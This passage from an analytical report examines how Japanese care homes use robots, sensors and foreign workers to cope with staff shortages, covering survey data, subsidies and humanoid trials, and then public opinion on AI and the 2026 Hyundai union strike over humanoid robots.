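Fees are the same everywhere, so homes compete on location, convenience and how good their care seems to be. When a device saves staff time, a nonprofit home therefore has reason to use that time to improve care instead of cutting staff. Better care may lengthen the waiting list, but it cannot bring in many more residents, because homes for permanent residents are already about 97% full. Consistent with this, the 2017 study finds no clear effect on revenue. It is therefore unclear how homes with fixed fees could have paid for 26% more staff, which is another reason to suspect that many of the additional staff worked short hours or replaced regular employees.

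Legal staffing minimums could also stop homes from cutting jobs when robots save labor, but they probably don't explain why most homes with robots kept their staff. Japanese homes must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. Eggleston and colleagues point out that the average home is far above this minimum, with one for every 1.2 residents in permanent homes and every 1.5 in rehabilitation homes. The true margin is smaller, because these ratios count part-timers as whole workers and some of the staff also serve people living at home. A home at the minimum that loses a worker may have to leave beds empty, so a robot that keeps one worker from quitting can protect the fees for three residents.

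A more practical limit is that residents need care around the clock. The average home for permanent residents houses 62 people, so the law requires 21 care workers or nurses. If each worked 40 hours a week, an average of only five would be on duty at a time, and few homes could manage with that, even with sensors.

### Less strain, but little proof of less work

Most nursing home managers say that robots help staff. In January 2020 the researchers surveyed more than 700 managers, of whom 86% agreed that wearable transfer aids reduce physical burdens such as pain, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve mental stress. Workers seem less convinced. In a government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced their psychological burden, and 32% said they visited residents' rooms less often.

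Robots that reduce strain on staff do not necessarily reduce their work. The 2021 version describes a government pilot in 40 homes, where managers reported that monitoring robots allowed one employee to give help that had previously taken several, but that the time required did not fall. Care workers who used free-standing aids said the devices took time to operate but made care safer and improved communication.

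Reviews of research in other countries are no more encouraging. Eggleston and colleagues cite a 2024 review of nursing staff's views, which found wide agreement that robots should reduce workload but few studies showing that technology consistently did so. Other reviews they cite found that robots create new work, because someone has to maintain them, deal with technical problems and help residents use them. *Two-Year Use of Care Robot Zora in Dutch Nursing Homes* (Huisman and Kort, 2019) followed the humanoid Zora in 14 care organizations, where staff named its start-up time as one of several barriers.

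Software has saved time in some small tests. The review *Application Scenarios for Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Care* describes a system for homes with dementia patients that cut the time nurses spent monitoring residents from more than 150 minutes a day to about 90. In another test, with 10 nurses over six months, a scheduling system reduced the time they spent on supervision and false alarms, and they spent more time on direct care. These before-and-after results come from very few workplaces, but they suggest that saving time on checking and planning is easier than saving it on lifting and washing.

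*Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites evidence that about half of the Japanese facilities that introduced robotic care equipment seem not to use it effectively. The 2017 survey counts these facilities as adopters, which makes an average increase of 28% in care workers even harder to believe.

### Hours, residents and newer machines

The most useful missing figure is hours of care per resident. Robots ease the labor shortage if they let a home provide the same care with fewer hours of work. If the home instead employs more people for more hours, its residents may be better off, but it competes harder for scarce workers, which may make hiring even harder for nearby homes. Neither study follows workers between homes, so lower turnover in homes with robots could partly mean that other homes hire fewer workers than they otherwise would have.

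Evidence on residents is weaker than evidence on staff. The 2017 study has no direct measures of residents' health, and its only evidence that quality may have improved is higher nurse staffing. The later study measures ulcers, restraints and falls but cannot show what caused the changes. A government could learn more by choosing at random which applicant homes receive robot subsidies, and recording staff hours and residents' health before and after.

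It is also unclear how well findings about devices from 2017 apply to current ones. Most of the older devices did one task, while newer systems can use AI to recognize dangerous situations, support people with dementia or organize the work of a whole shift. Eggleston and colleagues argue that the early data are still valuable because other countries, including the United States, South Korea and China, are now at a similar stage of adoption. But a South Korean home that buys its first robot in 2026 will buy a newer model. The early data are a better guide to how homes handle a device that helps with part of a job than to what they would do with a machine that could wash, dress and lift a resident on its own. With such a machine, many homes could legally cut jobs because they employ more staff than the law requires.

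## What care homes buy: sensors, lifting robots or foreign workers

Japanese nursing homes have responded to their labor shortage mainly with sensors, software and foreign workers, and much less with robots that lift or move people. The best recent evidence is a survey by the Welfare and Medical Service Agency (WAM), a public body that lends to care providers. WAM contacted 3,342 nonprofit operators of special nursing homes, which mostly house permanent residents with severe needs, in November and December 2025. Of these, 25.3% replied, describing 935 homes with an average of 96 places. The operators were WAM's borrowers or members of its survey panel, so they are not a random sample.

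*2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) reports that 64.0% of these homes lacked staff who work directly with residents, down from 69.0% a year earlier. But the average shortage in the understaffed homes grew from 3.6 to 5.5 people. Averaged over all homes, including fully staffed ones, the shortage rose from about 2.5 to 3.5 workers per home. Some of the increase may come from a change in how WAM recorded the answers, because no home in 2025 reported a gap of four to five people, compared with 12% the year before. Hiring was certainly hard, with 4.07 openings per applicant in care jobs in October 2025, compared with 1.10 in all occupations.

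The table shows what the homes had bought. The figures come from WAM's *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査結果* (2026), the full results of the survey.

| Share of 935 homes | In use | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Software for care records and billing | 95.1% | 3.9% |
| Tablets and smartphones | 75.6% | 11.3% |
| Monitoring devices, such as bed sensors | 70.6% | 15.2% |
| Headsets for staff | 25.5% | 23.0% |
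| Transfer robots | 25.2% | 10.3% |
| Monitoring or communication robots | 18.5% | 12.6% |
| Bathing robots | 14.2% | 8.7% |
| Mobility robots | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Toileting robots | 2.7% | 7.7% |

In 2017, Eggleston and colleagues found monitoring devices in 14.9% of homes and transfer aids in 7.7%. Their survey and WAM's sampled different homes, and WAM counts most sensors as information technology, not robots. Even so, both kinds of device have clearly spread, and far more homes now have sensors than transfer aids. A bed sensor requires little work from staff after installation, but they have to fetch a transfer robot, position it and fit it to the resident every time they use it.

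### Why a shortage doesn't pay for machines

Because their fees are fixed, special nursing homes cannot quickly match pay rises in other industries. Among the homes short of staff, 77.9% blamed wages below those of other industries, up from 65.7% a year earlier. A smaller majority, 62.7%, blamed a shrinking local workforce, so most managers also see aging as a cause of their shortage.

Care wages are rising, partly because the minimum wage is. The minimum wage went up by 66 yen in 2025, to a national average of 1,121 yen an hour, and 90.6% of homes raised pay as a result. The median number of regular employees who got a raise was 26, and their median raise was 5,615 yen a month. For non-regular employees, the medians were 12 people and 5,000 yen a month. A home at all four medians would spend about 2.5 million yen more a year, before bonuses and social insurance, which leaves less money for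 robots. According to WAM, 43.4% of the homes were already running a deficit before this increase.

If the remaining staff cover an empty post, the home collects the same fees and saves a salary. The staff take on the extra work, and 52.7% of short-staffed homes said they were using more overtime. The home loses income only when it has to turn people away. Of the short-staffed homes, 13.7% were limiting admissions, either to the home itself or to attached services such as day care. Those homes have the strongest financial reason to buy a machine, but they may have the least money and time to introduce one.

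Some homes may shrink or close instead. Among short-staffed homes, 8.4% (about 5% of all homes surveyed) were considering cutting or closing services, up from 4.6% in fiscal 2022 and the highest share since the survey began. The share was 10.3% in the mostly rural areas where homes get no regional addition to their fees, and 3.5% in the highest-cost urban areas. 溝川 suggests that rural homes are losing residents as well as workers. Aging could then leave fewer homes that could install care robots, much as workshops without a successor close before they automate.

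Of the 540 homes with no care robot, 85.8% gave the purchase cost as a reason for not having one, 56.5% the cost and trouble of upkeep, and 51.1% the possibility that staff might not learn to use it well. About a quarter said no practical product existed, and only 15.9% saw no need for one.

The average care robot costs about 400,000 yen, and the transfer-care version of the wearable robot HAL costs 2 million, according to *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* (Nguyen and Saito, 2025). These prices are high for a home in deficit, but homes spend similar sums on recruitment. Those that hired through private agencies paid an average of 3.48 million yen in fees in a year, enough to buy more than eight average robots. They probably pay this much because an agency supplies someone who can fill the post, while a robot helps with one part of the job. One manager told WAM that information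 technology was no match for one more full-time employee.

Subsidies lower the price of devices, but some providers still struggle to buy them. The City of Nagoya's 2026 scheme for disability service providers covers up to 300,000 yen per device, or 1 million yen for devices used in transfers or bathing, but excludes maintenance and communication charges. A provider buying a 2-million-yen HAL would still pay at least half. In the WAM survey, one home said it couldn't pay the full price up front, and the subsidy would arrive only after it had paid. Another buys subsidized sensor beds every year, but a yearly limit on the number of beds means it will take years to equip every resident. It can't afford other devices without help.

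The staff shortage itself also makes adoption harder. When WAM asked 917 homes what made it hard to improve their working methods, 56.4% said they had no staff to spare and 54.3% said they had no money to spare. This is consistent with the OECD's suggestion that Japanese companies with severe shortages find it harder to introduce AI.

### Fees and staffing rules that reward technology

In 2024 the Japanese government added a productivity supplement to care fees. It rewards homes for continuing to use technology after installing it, unlike a purchase subsidy. The Digital Agency's *Field Productivity Dashboard* tracks how many homes receive each of the supplement's two tiers.

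Under the health ministry's fee schedule, the upper tier pays 100 units a month per resident and the lower tier pays 10, with a unit worth about 10 yen. A home with 96 residents would receive about 1.15 million yen a year on the upper tier or 115,000 yen on the lower. The lower tier requires at least one type of technology, a staff committee on safety and workload, and yearly data. The upper tier requires sensors in every room, headsets for the care staff, electronic records and evidence that the home's methods have worked. Upper-tier payments could cover a HAL in less than two years if the home didn't have to spend them on sensors and headsets first. Lower-tier payments would take about three and a half years to cover an average robot.

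The government has also relaxed some staffing rules. Since April 2024, private care homes that use technology and share out tasks have been able to employ 0.9 care workers or nurses for every three residents instead of the usual one, if they show that care and working conditions have not suffered. A home with 60 residents would need 18 care workers and nurses instead of 20. Special nursing homes keep the usual ratio, but since 2021 those of the older type, with shared or ordinary single rooms, have been able to run nights with fewer workers if they have sensors for all residents and headsets for staff. For homes with 26 to 60 residents, the night minimum falls from 2 workers to the equivalent of 1.6.

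The change probably matters more at night than during the day, because most homes employ far more people than the overall ratio requires. It may not make night shifts easier for staff. One home in the WAM survey said sensors had reduced its night rounds, but staff now had to respond to frequent alarms, and the home had cut the night shift to a minimum.

The Digital Agency uses staffing ratios as one measure of whether productivity efforts are working. The ratio is a poor guide on its own because a home can have fewer staff per resident either because sensors save work or because nobody replaced workers who quit. Overtime hours, staff turnover and residents' health would help distinguish these cases.

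### Foreign workers

The share of homes employing foreign workers rose from 44.9% in fiscal 2021 to 65.1% in 2025. The 609 homes that gave details had 3,862 foreign workers, or 6.3 each on average. That is more than the 5.5 workers the average short-staffed home lacks, so a typical home with foreign workers would be much shorter of staff without them.

In *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, Vogt and König (2021) recount an interview that one of them conducted in 2006 with a senior member of Japan's governing party. He or she said the country would not need migrant care workers, because its success with robots and information technology would prevent a shortage. About two decades later, the number of homes in the WAM survey that employed foreigners was 2.6 times the number that used transfer robots.

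The most common route, used by 42.5% of the foreign workers, is a visa for "specified skilled workers", who can stay for up to five years. Another 19.2% were technical interns, and 14.5% held a visa for qualified care workers. Among homes that have employed foreigners, 55.3% said it brought them young workers and 53.4% said it brought motivated ones, but only 28.3% expected long-term employment. One home reported that most of its foreign staff moved to cities after three years.

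Foreign workers are also expensive to bring in. Among homes that employed none, 54.0% mentioned costs such as housing and qualifications, and 48.2% said they could not provide training. Homes in high-cost urban areas were more likely to employ foreigners (76.2%) than homes in the mostly rural areas without a fee addition (59.0%). Immigration therefore helps less in the areas where homes are most likely to consider closing.

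Immigration reduced Danish firms' demand for robots, but it is unclear whether foreign workers have the same effect in nursing homes. A foreign care worker can do nearly the whole job, which makes a robot less urgent. But technology can also make it easier to employ foreigners. Vogt and König note that devices can help foreign workers fill in residents' records in Japanese, and 41.4% of the homes without foreign staff worried about foreign workers' Japanese. The survey results do not include a comparison of robot ownership in homes with and without foreign workers. Such a comparison could mislead, because large homes are more likely to employ foreigners and may also have more money for machines.

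### Why some devices go unused

In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes watching staff at a Japanese nursing home try three robots. Care workers stopped using Hug, a lifting robot, after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took time they wanted to spend with residents. The humanoid robot Pepper could lead exercises, but residents joined in only when a care worker stood next to it and copied its movements. Paro, a robot seal, was more popular, but staff still had to supervise it, and one resident became so attached that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. Wright concluded that the robots added to the staff's work because someone had to move, clean, explain and watch them.

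Wright studied only one home, which used early models of the robots, but managers reported similar problems in 2025. According to WAM, one home stopped using its wearable "muscle suits" because they took too long to put on. Another said a robot kept one employee occupied whenever it was in use, and a third had bought a communication robot that frightened residents. Homes in older buildings may also need to make room to move and store a transfer robot. The comments give reasons why devices fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because WAM published only a selection of them.

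Vogt and König visited four care homes in 2019 and interviewed their managers. They found that information technology saved more time than robots, mainly on paperwork. Robots had some potential to reduce physical strain, but staff were reluctant to use them and often had to adapt their work to the machines. One home had shrunk to fewer than 20 residents because it could not find staff.

Most homes that own robots are more positive:

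| What homes said had happened | With information technology (931 homes) | With care robots (395 homes) |
|---|---|---|
| The burden on staff fell | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Care improved | 28.4% | 35.4% |
| Staff coordinated more easily | 55.7% | 21.3% |
| Overtime fell or leave became easier to take | 18.0% | 11.6% |
| No real effect | 1.3% | 3.5% |

Some homes added that robots helped prevent back pain, or that residents who need two helpers no longer had to wait. These answers come from operators that chose to buy the robots and may judge them generously. Still, the high figure for reduced burden makes it seem unlikely that most robots sit unused.

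Wright's account and the survey can both be right if robots make work lighter without reducing hours, as the staffing studies also suggest. Only about one home in nine said robots had reduced overtime or made leave easier to take.

Lighter work can still ease a shortage if it persuades people to stay. Among the 800 homes that lost care workers or nurses in fiscal 2024, 36.5% gave poor health as a reason for departures, and lifting robots might prevent some of these. But 56.1% said staff had left for another care employer, and keeping those people would leave the other employers with fewer staff.

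### Acceptance by older people, and care technology in other countries

Residents, as well as staff, have to accept a device. Chiba University researchers led by Sayuri Suwa surveyed people in Japan, Ireland and Finland about robots for care at home. In all three countries, willingness to use one was related to how familiar people were with robots and which uses they considered ethically acceptable. This suggests that acceptance can grow with experience, but stated willingness is weak evidence of what people will do. Nguyen and Saito asked seven Japanese care students about devices they had just tried. The students mentioned shame, discomfort and loss of privacy as drawbacks, but also thought robots could relieve loneliness. We can't tell from seven students how common such reactions are among residents.

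South Korea has put much of its effort into technology for older people who live alone. By 2025, more than 10,000 of them had a Hyodol, a talking doll that reminds its owner to take medicine and can alert a social worker if it detects no movement. Local governments also use CareCall, an AI system from the internet company Naver that telephones people to ask about their health, meals and sleep. Through observation and interviews with 34 users, operators and developers, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that CareCall eased loneliness and reduced the workload of public health staff, but could not always give users the personal help they wanted. A telephone system can save work here because checking on people is a separate task that needs no physical contact, but it does not reduce the number of people needed to wash or lift someone.

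One of the more rigorous evaluations took place in Norway, where Jøranson and colleagues (2015) ran a randomized trial with 60 nursing home residents who had dementia or similar impairments. Some residents spent time in groups with Paro, a robotic seal, twice a week for 12 weeks. Three months after the sessions ended, they were less agitated and depressed than residents who received usual care. A staff member led each session, so Paro improved care without reducing the staff's work.

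In England, Howard and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 495 people with dementia who lived at home to receive either a full set of assistive technology, chosen to suit their needs, or a basic set with devices such as smoke detectors and pendant alarms. The full set did not significantly delay their move into residential care. More sensors may therefore not reduce demand for nursing homes, though the trial did not test sensors inside these facilities. Nguyen and Saito describe care robots as already widespread in Denmark and the Netherlands, but give no figures.

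### Humanoids on trial

Current devices each help with only one task, a limitation that a humanoid robot might avoid. In March 2026 the Japanese company Zeals tested a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid, at the University of Tsukuba Hospital. Zeals supplied the software, defined the robot's tasks and designed its actions, according to Caixin's *AI Startup Gives Chinese Robots a Lesson in Japanese Hospitality* (2026).

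The trial took place in the hospital lobby on three evenings, from 7 to 9 p.m., after outpatient hours. The company reports (ZEALS (2026)) that the robot walked without a human operator, avoided traffic cones and pedestrians, and found its way from the entrance to places such as the blood collection room. It also gave spoken directions and carried items. The only fault the company mentions is a brief loss of power to the speakers. It does not say how many attempts the robot made or how often anyone had to help. The director said the hospital would consider using such robots within one to two years. None of the tasks involved touching a patient, and a quiet lobby is much easier to navigate than a busy ward.

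Zeals has since introduced the D1, a wheeled humanoid robot that is 129 cm tall and costs 5 million yen. Each arm can lift up to 5 kg (PCWPlus, *Japán 10 millió AI-vezérelt humanoid robotot állítana munkába 2040-ig*), so the robot can carry a meal but not help lift a resident. In August 2026 it guided visitors and cleaned tables at a hospital in Nagoya. A photograph in *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows it carrying dishes on a tray there.

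The D1 did less well at a care facility in Tokyo. It understood spoken requests and delivered items, but its arm shook and it failed several times when it tried to pour from a glass jug. This account comes from iFeng's *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车* (2026), a secondhand Chinese report, so the details are less certain than the general picture. Pouring a drink is one of a care worker's simpler tasks. Washing or dressing a frail person takes finer control of force, and a mistake could injure them.

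Some care companies are investing in humanoid robots before the technology is ready. Charm Care, which runs private homes for older people, agreed in October 2026 to buy 300 million yen of shares in the humanoid maker donut robotics, according to the press release *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026). The two companies had been experimenting together since July. A listed company can afford this kind of investment more easily than a small nonprofit home in deficit.

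For now, simpler machines do more of the routine carrying. Toyota Memorial Hospital has used 24 wheeled robots called Potaro since May 2023 to take medicines, specimens and other items to its wards. Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro* reports that by January 2026 the robots had traveled 27,000 km and completed 99% of their deliveries. If all 24 ran throughout that period, each averaged a little over 1 km a day, which saves staff some walking but only a small part of a nurse's shift.

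## Political reception: public opinion, immigration and unions

People in older countries are not consistently less worried about AI than people in younger ones. Governments in East Asia often argue that if employers buy machines because they cannot find workers, the machines should threaten few jobs and give voters and unions little reason to object. Voters and workers are harder to convince. In 2026 the union at South Korea's largest carmaker went on strike partly over humanoid robots, although South Korea is aging faster than almost any other country.

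### How East Asian governments present AI

*From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how policymakers in South Korea, Japan, China, Taiwan and Singapore treat AI mainly as a way to get more out of a limited workforce. Employers there struggle to hire because the workforce is shrinking, people's skills do not match the vacant jobs, and politics and law limit immigration. The American debate, by contrast, is largely about which office workers AI will displace.

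The governments' plans describe an "AI society" in which AI changes how factories, services and training work, and people in every sector and class can benefit if the state manages the change well. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang claim only that East Asian governments share a willingness to push ahead with AI, not that they follow a single model. South Korea, for example, started a project in 2024 to create 500 AI factories by 2030, according to the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Japan has set national targets for robots.

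This is good evidence of how governments justify their plans, but it does not show that voters agree. Governments have their own reasons to like the argument. A country with more retired people needs output to pay for pensions and care, and the treasury can tax that output whether a person or a robot produces it, but workers are paid only for work that people do. Presenting AI as the answer to a shortage of workers also lets a government put off an unpopular decision about immigration.

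The argument is weakest for young graduates. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang point out that universities have increased the supply of graduates, while demand for labor has stayed strong in services, skilled trades, factories and farming. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung says AI may eventually ease the effects of aging in South Korea, but describes the immediate problem as a severe youth employment crisis.

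### Are people in older countries less worried?

The broadest recent comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, which asked adults in 25 countries in the first half of 2025 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives results from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), with countries ordered by the age of their populations. The population shares for South Korea and the United States are approximate.

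| | Aged 65 or over | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Have heard a lot about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30% | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| Italy | 26% | 50% | 37% | 12% | 45% | 37% |
| Germany | 24% | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% | 70% |
| South Korea | 20% | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% | 55% |
| United States | 18% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 44% |

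Concern about AI is not lower in countries with older populations. Japan and Italy are the two oldest large countries, yet Italians are far more likely than Japanese people to be mainly concerned, and as likely as Americans. In India and Nigeria, which have young populations, only 19% and 24% are mainly concerned, fewer than in Japan. South Korea has the smallest share of mainly concerned people among the 25 countries surveyed. It is also aging unusually fast, so the speed of aging could matter more than how old the population already is, but one country is not enough to establish that.

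Much of the difference between countries comes from how many people said they were equally concerned and excited. Japan, Germany and South Korea have few people who are mainly concerned, but Japan and Germany do not have unusually many who are mainly excited. The share of people who are at least as concerned as excited is 83% in Japan, 82% in Germany and 77% in South Korea, compared with 87% in Italy and 88% in the United States. People in the first three countries may be less inclined to choose a side.

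Within countries, older people are usually more worried about AI than younger people. In Japan, 38% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about it, compared with 14% of those under 35. The gap was 15 points in Germany and 24 in Italy. Aging therefore enlarges the more worried group. If the share of Japanese adults aged 50 and over rose by 10 points and nobody's views changed, the share mainly concerned about AI would rise by about 2 points.

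Trust in government explains the differences between countries in concern about AI somewhat better than age does. Most Germans trust their country to regulate AI, while most Italians do not. In 19 of the 25 countries, people excited about AI trusted their own country to regulate it more than concerned people did. But enthusiasm for AI could also make people more trusting. Japan does not fit the pattern, because both trust and concern are low there.

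Unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to explain why South Koreans are calm about it. Only 21% had heard a lot about AI, and if ignorance kept people calm, this group should be the least excited. But 39% of them were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. News coverage may also differ between countries, but Pew asked how much people had heard, not whether it was favorable.

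### Worry about jobs

Pew's international question is a poor measure of worry about jobs, because people can be concerned about AI in daily life for other reasons, such as privacy, fraud or children's schoolwork. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 American adults directly what AI would do to the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Of these, 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). People aged 65 and over were the most likely to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life (59%) but the least likely to expect fewer jobs (63%, compared with 72% to 74% in the younger groups).

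Retirement could explain that pattern, because a retired person has no job to lose. An older electorate might worry more about AI in general and less about its effect on employment. But the differences by age are small compared with recent changes in opinion, which occurred while the population's age structure hardly changed. Among Americans under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, and the share mainly concerned about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

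About two thirds of online adults in South Korea agree that AI might replace their own jobs, compared with about half in the United States and China (S&P Global, 2026). The share is also about two thirds in India, a much younger country, though S&P Global describes the fear there as more intense. The survey covers people who shop and answer surveys online, not the whole population. Still, if a shrinking workforce made people feel secure, South Koreans should be less likely than Americans to think that AI could take their jobs, but they are more likely.

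In an older Pew survey described in Entrepreneur's *How Japanese Look At the Rising Trend of Automation*, majorities of Japanese respondents said that growing reliance on robots and computers would lead to joblessness and greater inequality. Japan already had the oldest population of any large country at the time.

### Robots or immigrants

The same older Pew survey only partly supports commentators' frequent description of Japan as a country that would prefer robots to immigrants. Just 23% of respondents wanted the government to admit more immigrants, but many of those who did not must also have expected robots to cause joblessness, so not wanting more immigrants did not mean supporting robots.

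The clearest test would describe an unfilled job, such as a night shift in a nursing home, then ask one randomly chosen group whether they would accept a foreign worker and another whether they would accept a machine. Most of the Japanese experiments vary only the description of the immigrant. The Stanford Japan Barometer, a large online survey, finds that Japanese people are very cautious about accepting foreign workers, increasingly so in recent years. They prefer highly skilled professionals who speak Japanese. Support rises when people hear about immigration as an economic benefit and falls when they hear about it as a matter of security or culture (Stanford FSI's *Japanese Public Sets High Bar for Immigrants*).

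People judge immigrants by the demand for their occupation as well as by their skills. In experiments in England and Japan, Kawakami and colleagues showed each participant one imaginary immigrant at a time and varied the person's skills separately from the demand for their occupation. Participants accepted low-skilled immigrants in occupations short of workers at least as readily as highly skilled immigrants in occupations with little demand. A care worker could therefore be as welcome as an engineer if care workers are scarce and engineers are in little demand.

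*Countering Public Opposition to Immigration* (Facchini, Margalit and Nakata, 2021) tested whether information about aging changes people's views. Japanese participants took what looked like a reading comprehension test, but some of the texts described problems that immigration could help with. In early results, support for admitting more immigrants rose by 21 percentage points among people who read about the pension system, 19 points among those who read about the shortage of caregivers for older people, and 15 points among those who read about the shrinking population.

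A shortage of workers is therefore an argument for immigrants as well as robots, and a government that keeps telling voters about the shortage may make them more willing to accept both. The effect is probably smaller outside an experiment, because voters also hear from politicians who oppose immigration.

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots. The preference reversed when they imagined losing their own jobs. Being replaced by a robot felt like less of a judgment on their worth, although they thought it was worse for their economic future. The experiments did not test reactions to foreign workers, but they suggest that answers depend heavily on whose job is at stake.

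People can also support a technology without wanting it in their homes. *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan* (Omori, Nagase and Usui, 2026) surveyed 4,951 married people about hypothetical home-cooking robots, which might free more married women to take jobs. It estimates that a subsidy covering two thirds of the price would barely increase adoption. Safety, reliability and privacy matter more in a kitchen than in a factory, where the robot's owner does not work next to it.

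In a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, Germany and the United States, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026). "AI development" covers far more than machines at work, so the result doesn't show that people would choose an immigrant over a robot, but it also doesn't support the idea that voters find machines uncontroversial.

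### Robots and radical-right voting in Europe

European elections provide evidence of how people reacted after robots arrived. In *We Were the Robots* (2019), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016, measuring each region's exposure to robots much as the studies of jobs did. Regions with more exposure moved toward nationalist and radical-right parties.

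Their second study, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), covers individual voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Measuring exposure by a person's current job would be misleading. Someone who lost a factory job to a robot and now works in a shop would count as unaffected. The researchers therefore estimated which occupations a similar person would have had before robots spread:

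*exposure = (sum over occupations of probability of being in the occupation × how easily machines can do it) × pace of robot adoption in the country that year*

People with higher exposure to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after controlling for other known influences, such as hostility to foreigners, traditional values and competition from imports. Signs of economic distress and political dissatisfaction were clear among individuals but hard to see in regional averages, because automation produces winners and losers in the same town. Similarly, total employment in Germany was stable despite machine operators' losses.

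Western Europe's population was aging throughout these years, so aging did not prevent a political reaction, but the studies do not show whether it weakened the reaction. Unemployment was high in much of Western Europe after 2008, and many people who lost factory jobs then could not count on finding another. A better test of whether a shortage of workers weakens the reaction would be to compare voters with equal exposure to robots in regions with many job vacancies and regions with few.

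Most radical-right parties campaign against immigration rather than robots. If automation increases support for these parties and they then restrict immigration, the Danish and German studies of immigration suggest that workers would become scarcer and employers would have more reason to automate. Nobody has tested this whole sequence, but if it holds, automation and political conflict would grow together.

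### The dispute at Hyundai Motor

Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the humanoid robot Atlas. At the CES technology fair in January 2026, the group announced that Atlas would begin sorting parts in 2028 at Metaplant America, its factory in Georgia. Other factories, including some in South Korea, would follow.

The union at Hyundai Motor responded on January 22 by warning that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without a labor-management agreement (The Korea Times, 2026). Its main argument was that three workers who each earn 100 million won cost 300 million won a year, while a robot needs only maintenance after the initial purchase (The Asia Business Daily, 2026).

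Published estimates put the price of an Atlas robot at about 200 million won and its maintenance at up to 14 million won a year. If it did all the work of an employee paid 100 million won a year, it would save 86 million won a year after maintenance and pay for itself in about two years and four months. If it did half the work, that would take about five and a half years. Nobody has yet shown that Atlas can do even half of that work on a car assembly line. The calculation depends on high pay and would be the same if South Korea had plenty of young workers.

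Management replied that the robots would do dangerous and repetitive tasks that people avoid and would create new kinds of work. The first claim is close to the governments' argument that machines fill jobs nobody wants. The union also worried about Hyundai's plan to raise the capacity of its Georgia factory from fewer than 100,000 vehicles a year to more than 500,000 by 2028, which it saw as a plan to move production out of South Korea. If production did move, robots in Georgia could replace workers in the Korean city of Ulsan.

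Hyundai Motor and its union began annual wage talks on May 6. The union's demands included "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" and a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). On June 24, more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to authorize a strike. A state mediation committee ended its efforts the next day, which made a strike legal.

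Partial strikes stopped some production lines in July. Yoo (2026), in *S. Korea*, described the July 15 stoppage as the first over humanoid robots in the global car industry. The company said it had made no decision and was still discussing the matter with the union. On August 21 the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. By the end, each member had been on strike for 60 hours, and the two daily shifts had lost a combined 120 hours of production. Industry estimates put the losses at about 55,200 vehicles and at least 2.3 trillion won in sales.

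The two sides reached a tentative deal on August 25. Members approved it on August 31, with 61.55% of 31,166 voters in favor, according to 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). The table compares the main issues with the reported terms.

| Issue | Settlement |
|---|---|
| No robots without the union's agreement | The company will share information about new projects and respond to changes in the industry jointly with the union. No veto was reported. |
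| Guaranteed employment | 500 new technical workers for South Korean plants: 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| Raising the retirement age from 60 to 65 | The company will do so if the law changes, without extending its existing pay cuts for workers near retirement |
| Pay | 100,000 won more a month, a bonus of 400% of base pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 shares |

The union valued the pay package at around 40 million won per member. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reports the company as saying that both sides regarded physical AI and robotics as essential to the company's survival. If so, the union gave up its principled opposition to these technologies but kept a claim to be informed.

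It is unclear how much the strike was about robots. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, calls new technology one of the key issues that delayed a deal. 헤럴드경제 lists the points of dispute as base pay, bonuses, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, and does not mention robots. The union had also gone on strike for 16 hours in 2025, before the January announcement. Pay and retirement could therefore have caused a strike without Atlas, though the robots gave workers another reason to support one and may have made it longer.

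The strike did not change Hyundai's published plan to start in Georgia in 2028. The Korean union does not bargain for workers there, so a company that expects resistance at home has a reason to try its robots abroad first. Hyundai had other reasons to choose Georgia, including a new factory and a 15% American tariff on its exports. But if companies often respond to unions by starting abroad, the first humanoid robots could go to younger countries, even though the shortage of workers at home would favor using them there first.

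### Why a national shortage is little comfort

A labor shortage protects workers who lose their jobs only if the vacant jobs are nearly as good as the ones they lost. At South Korea's 2026 minimum wage, a full-time job pays about 26 million won a year. A Hyundai worker who earned 100 million won and had to take such a job would lose about 74 million won a year, even in a nationwide labor shortage. The jobs that stay vacant longest, such as those in nursing homes, also tend to be poorly paid.

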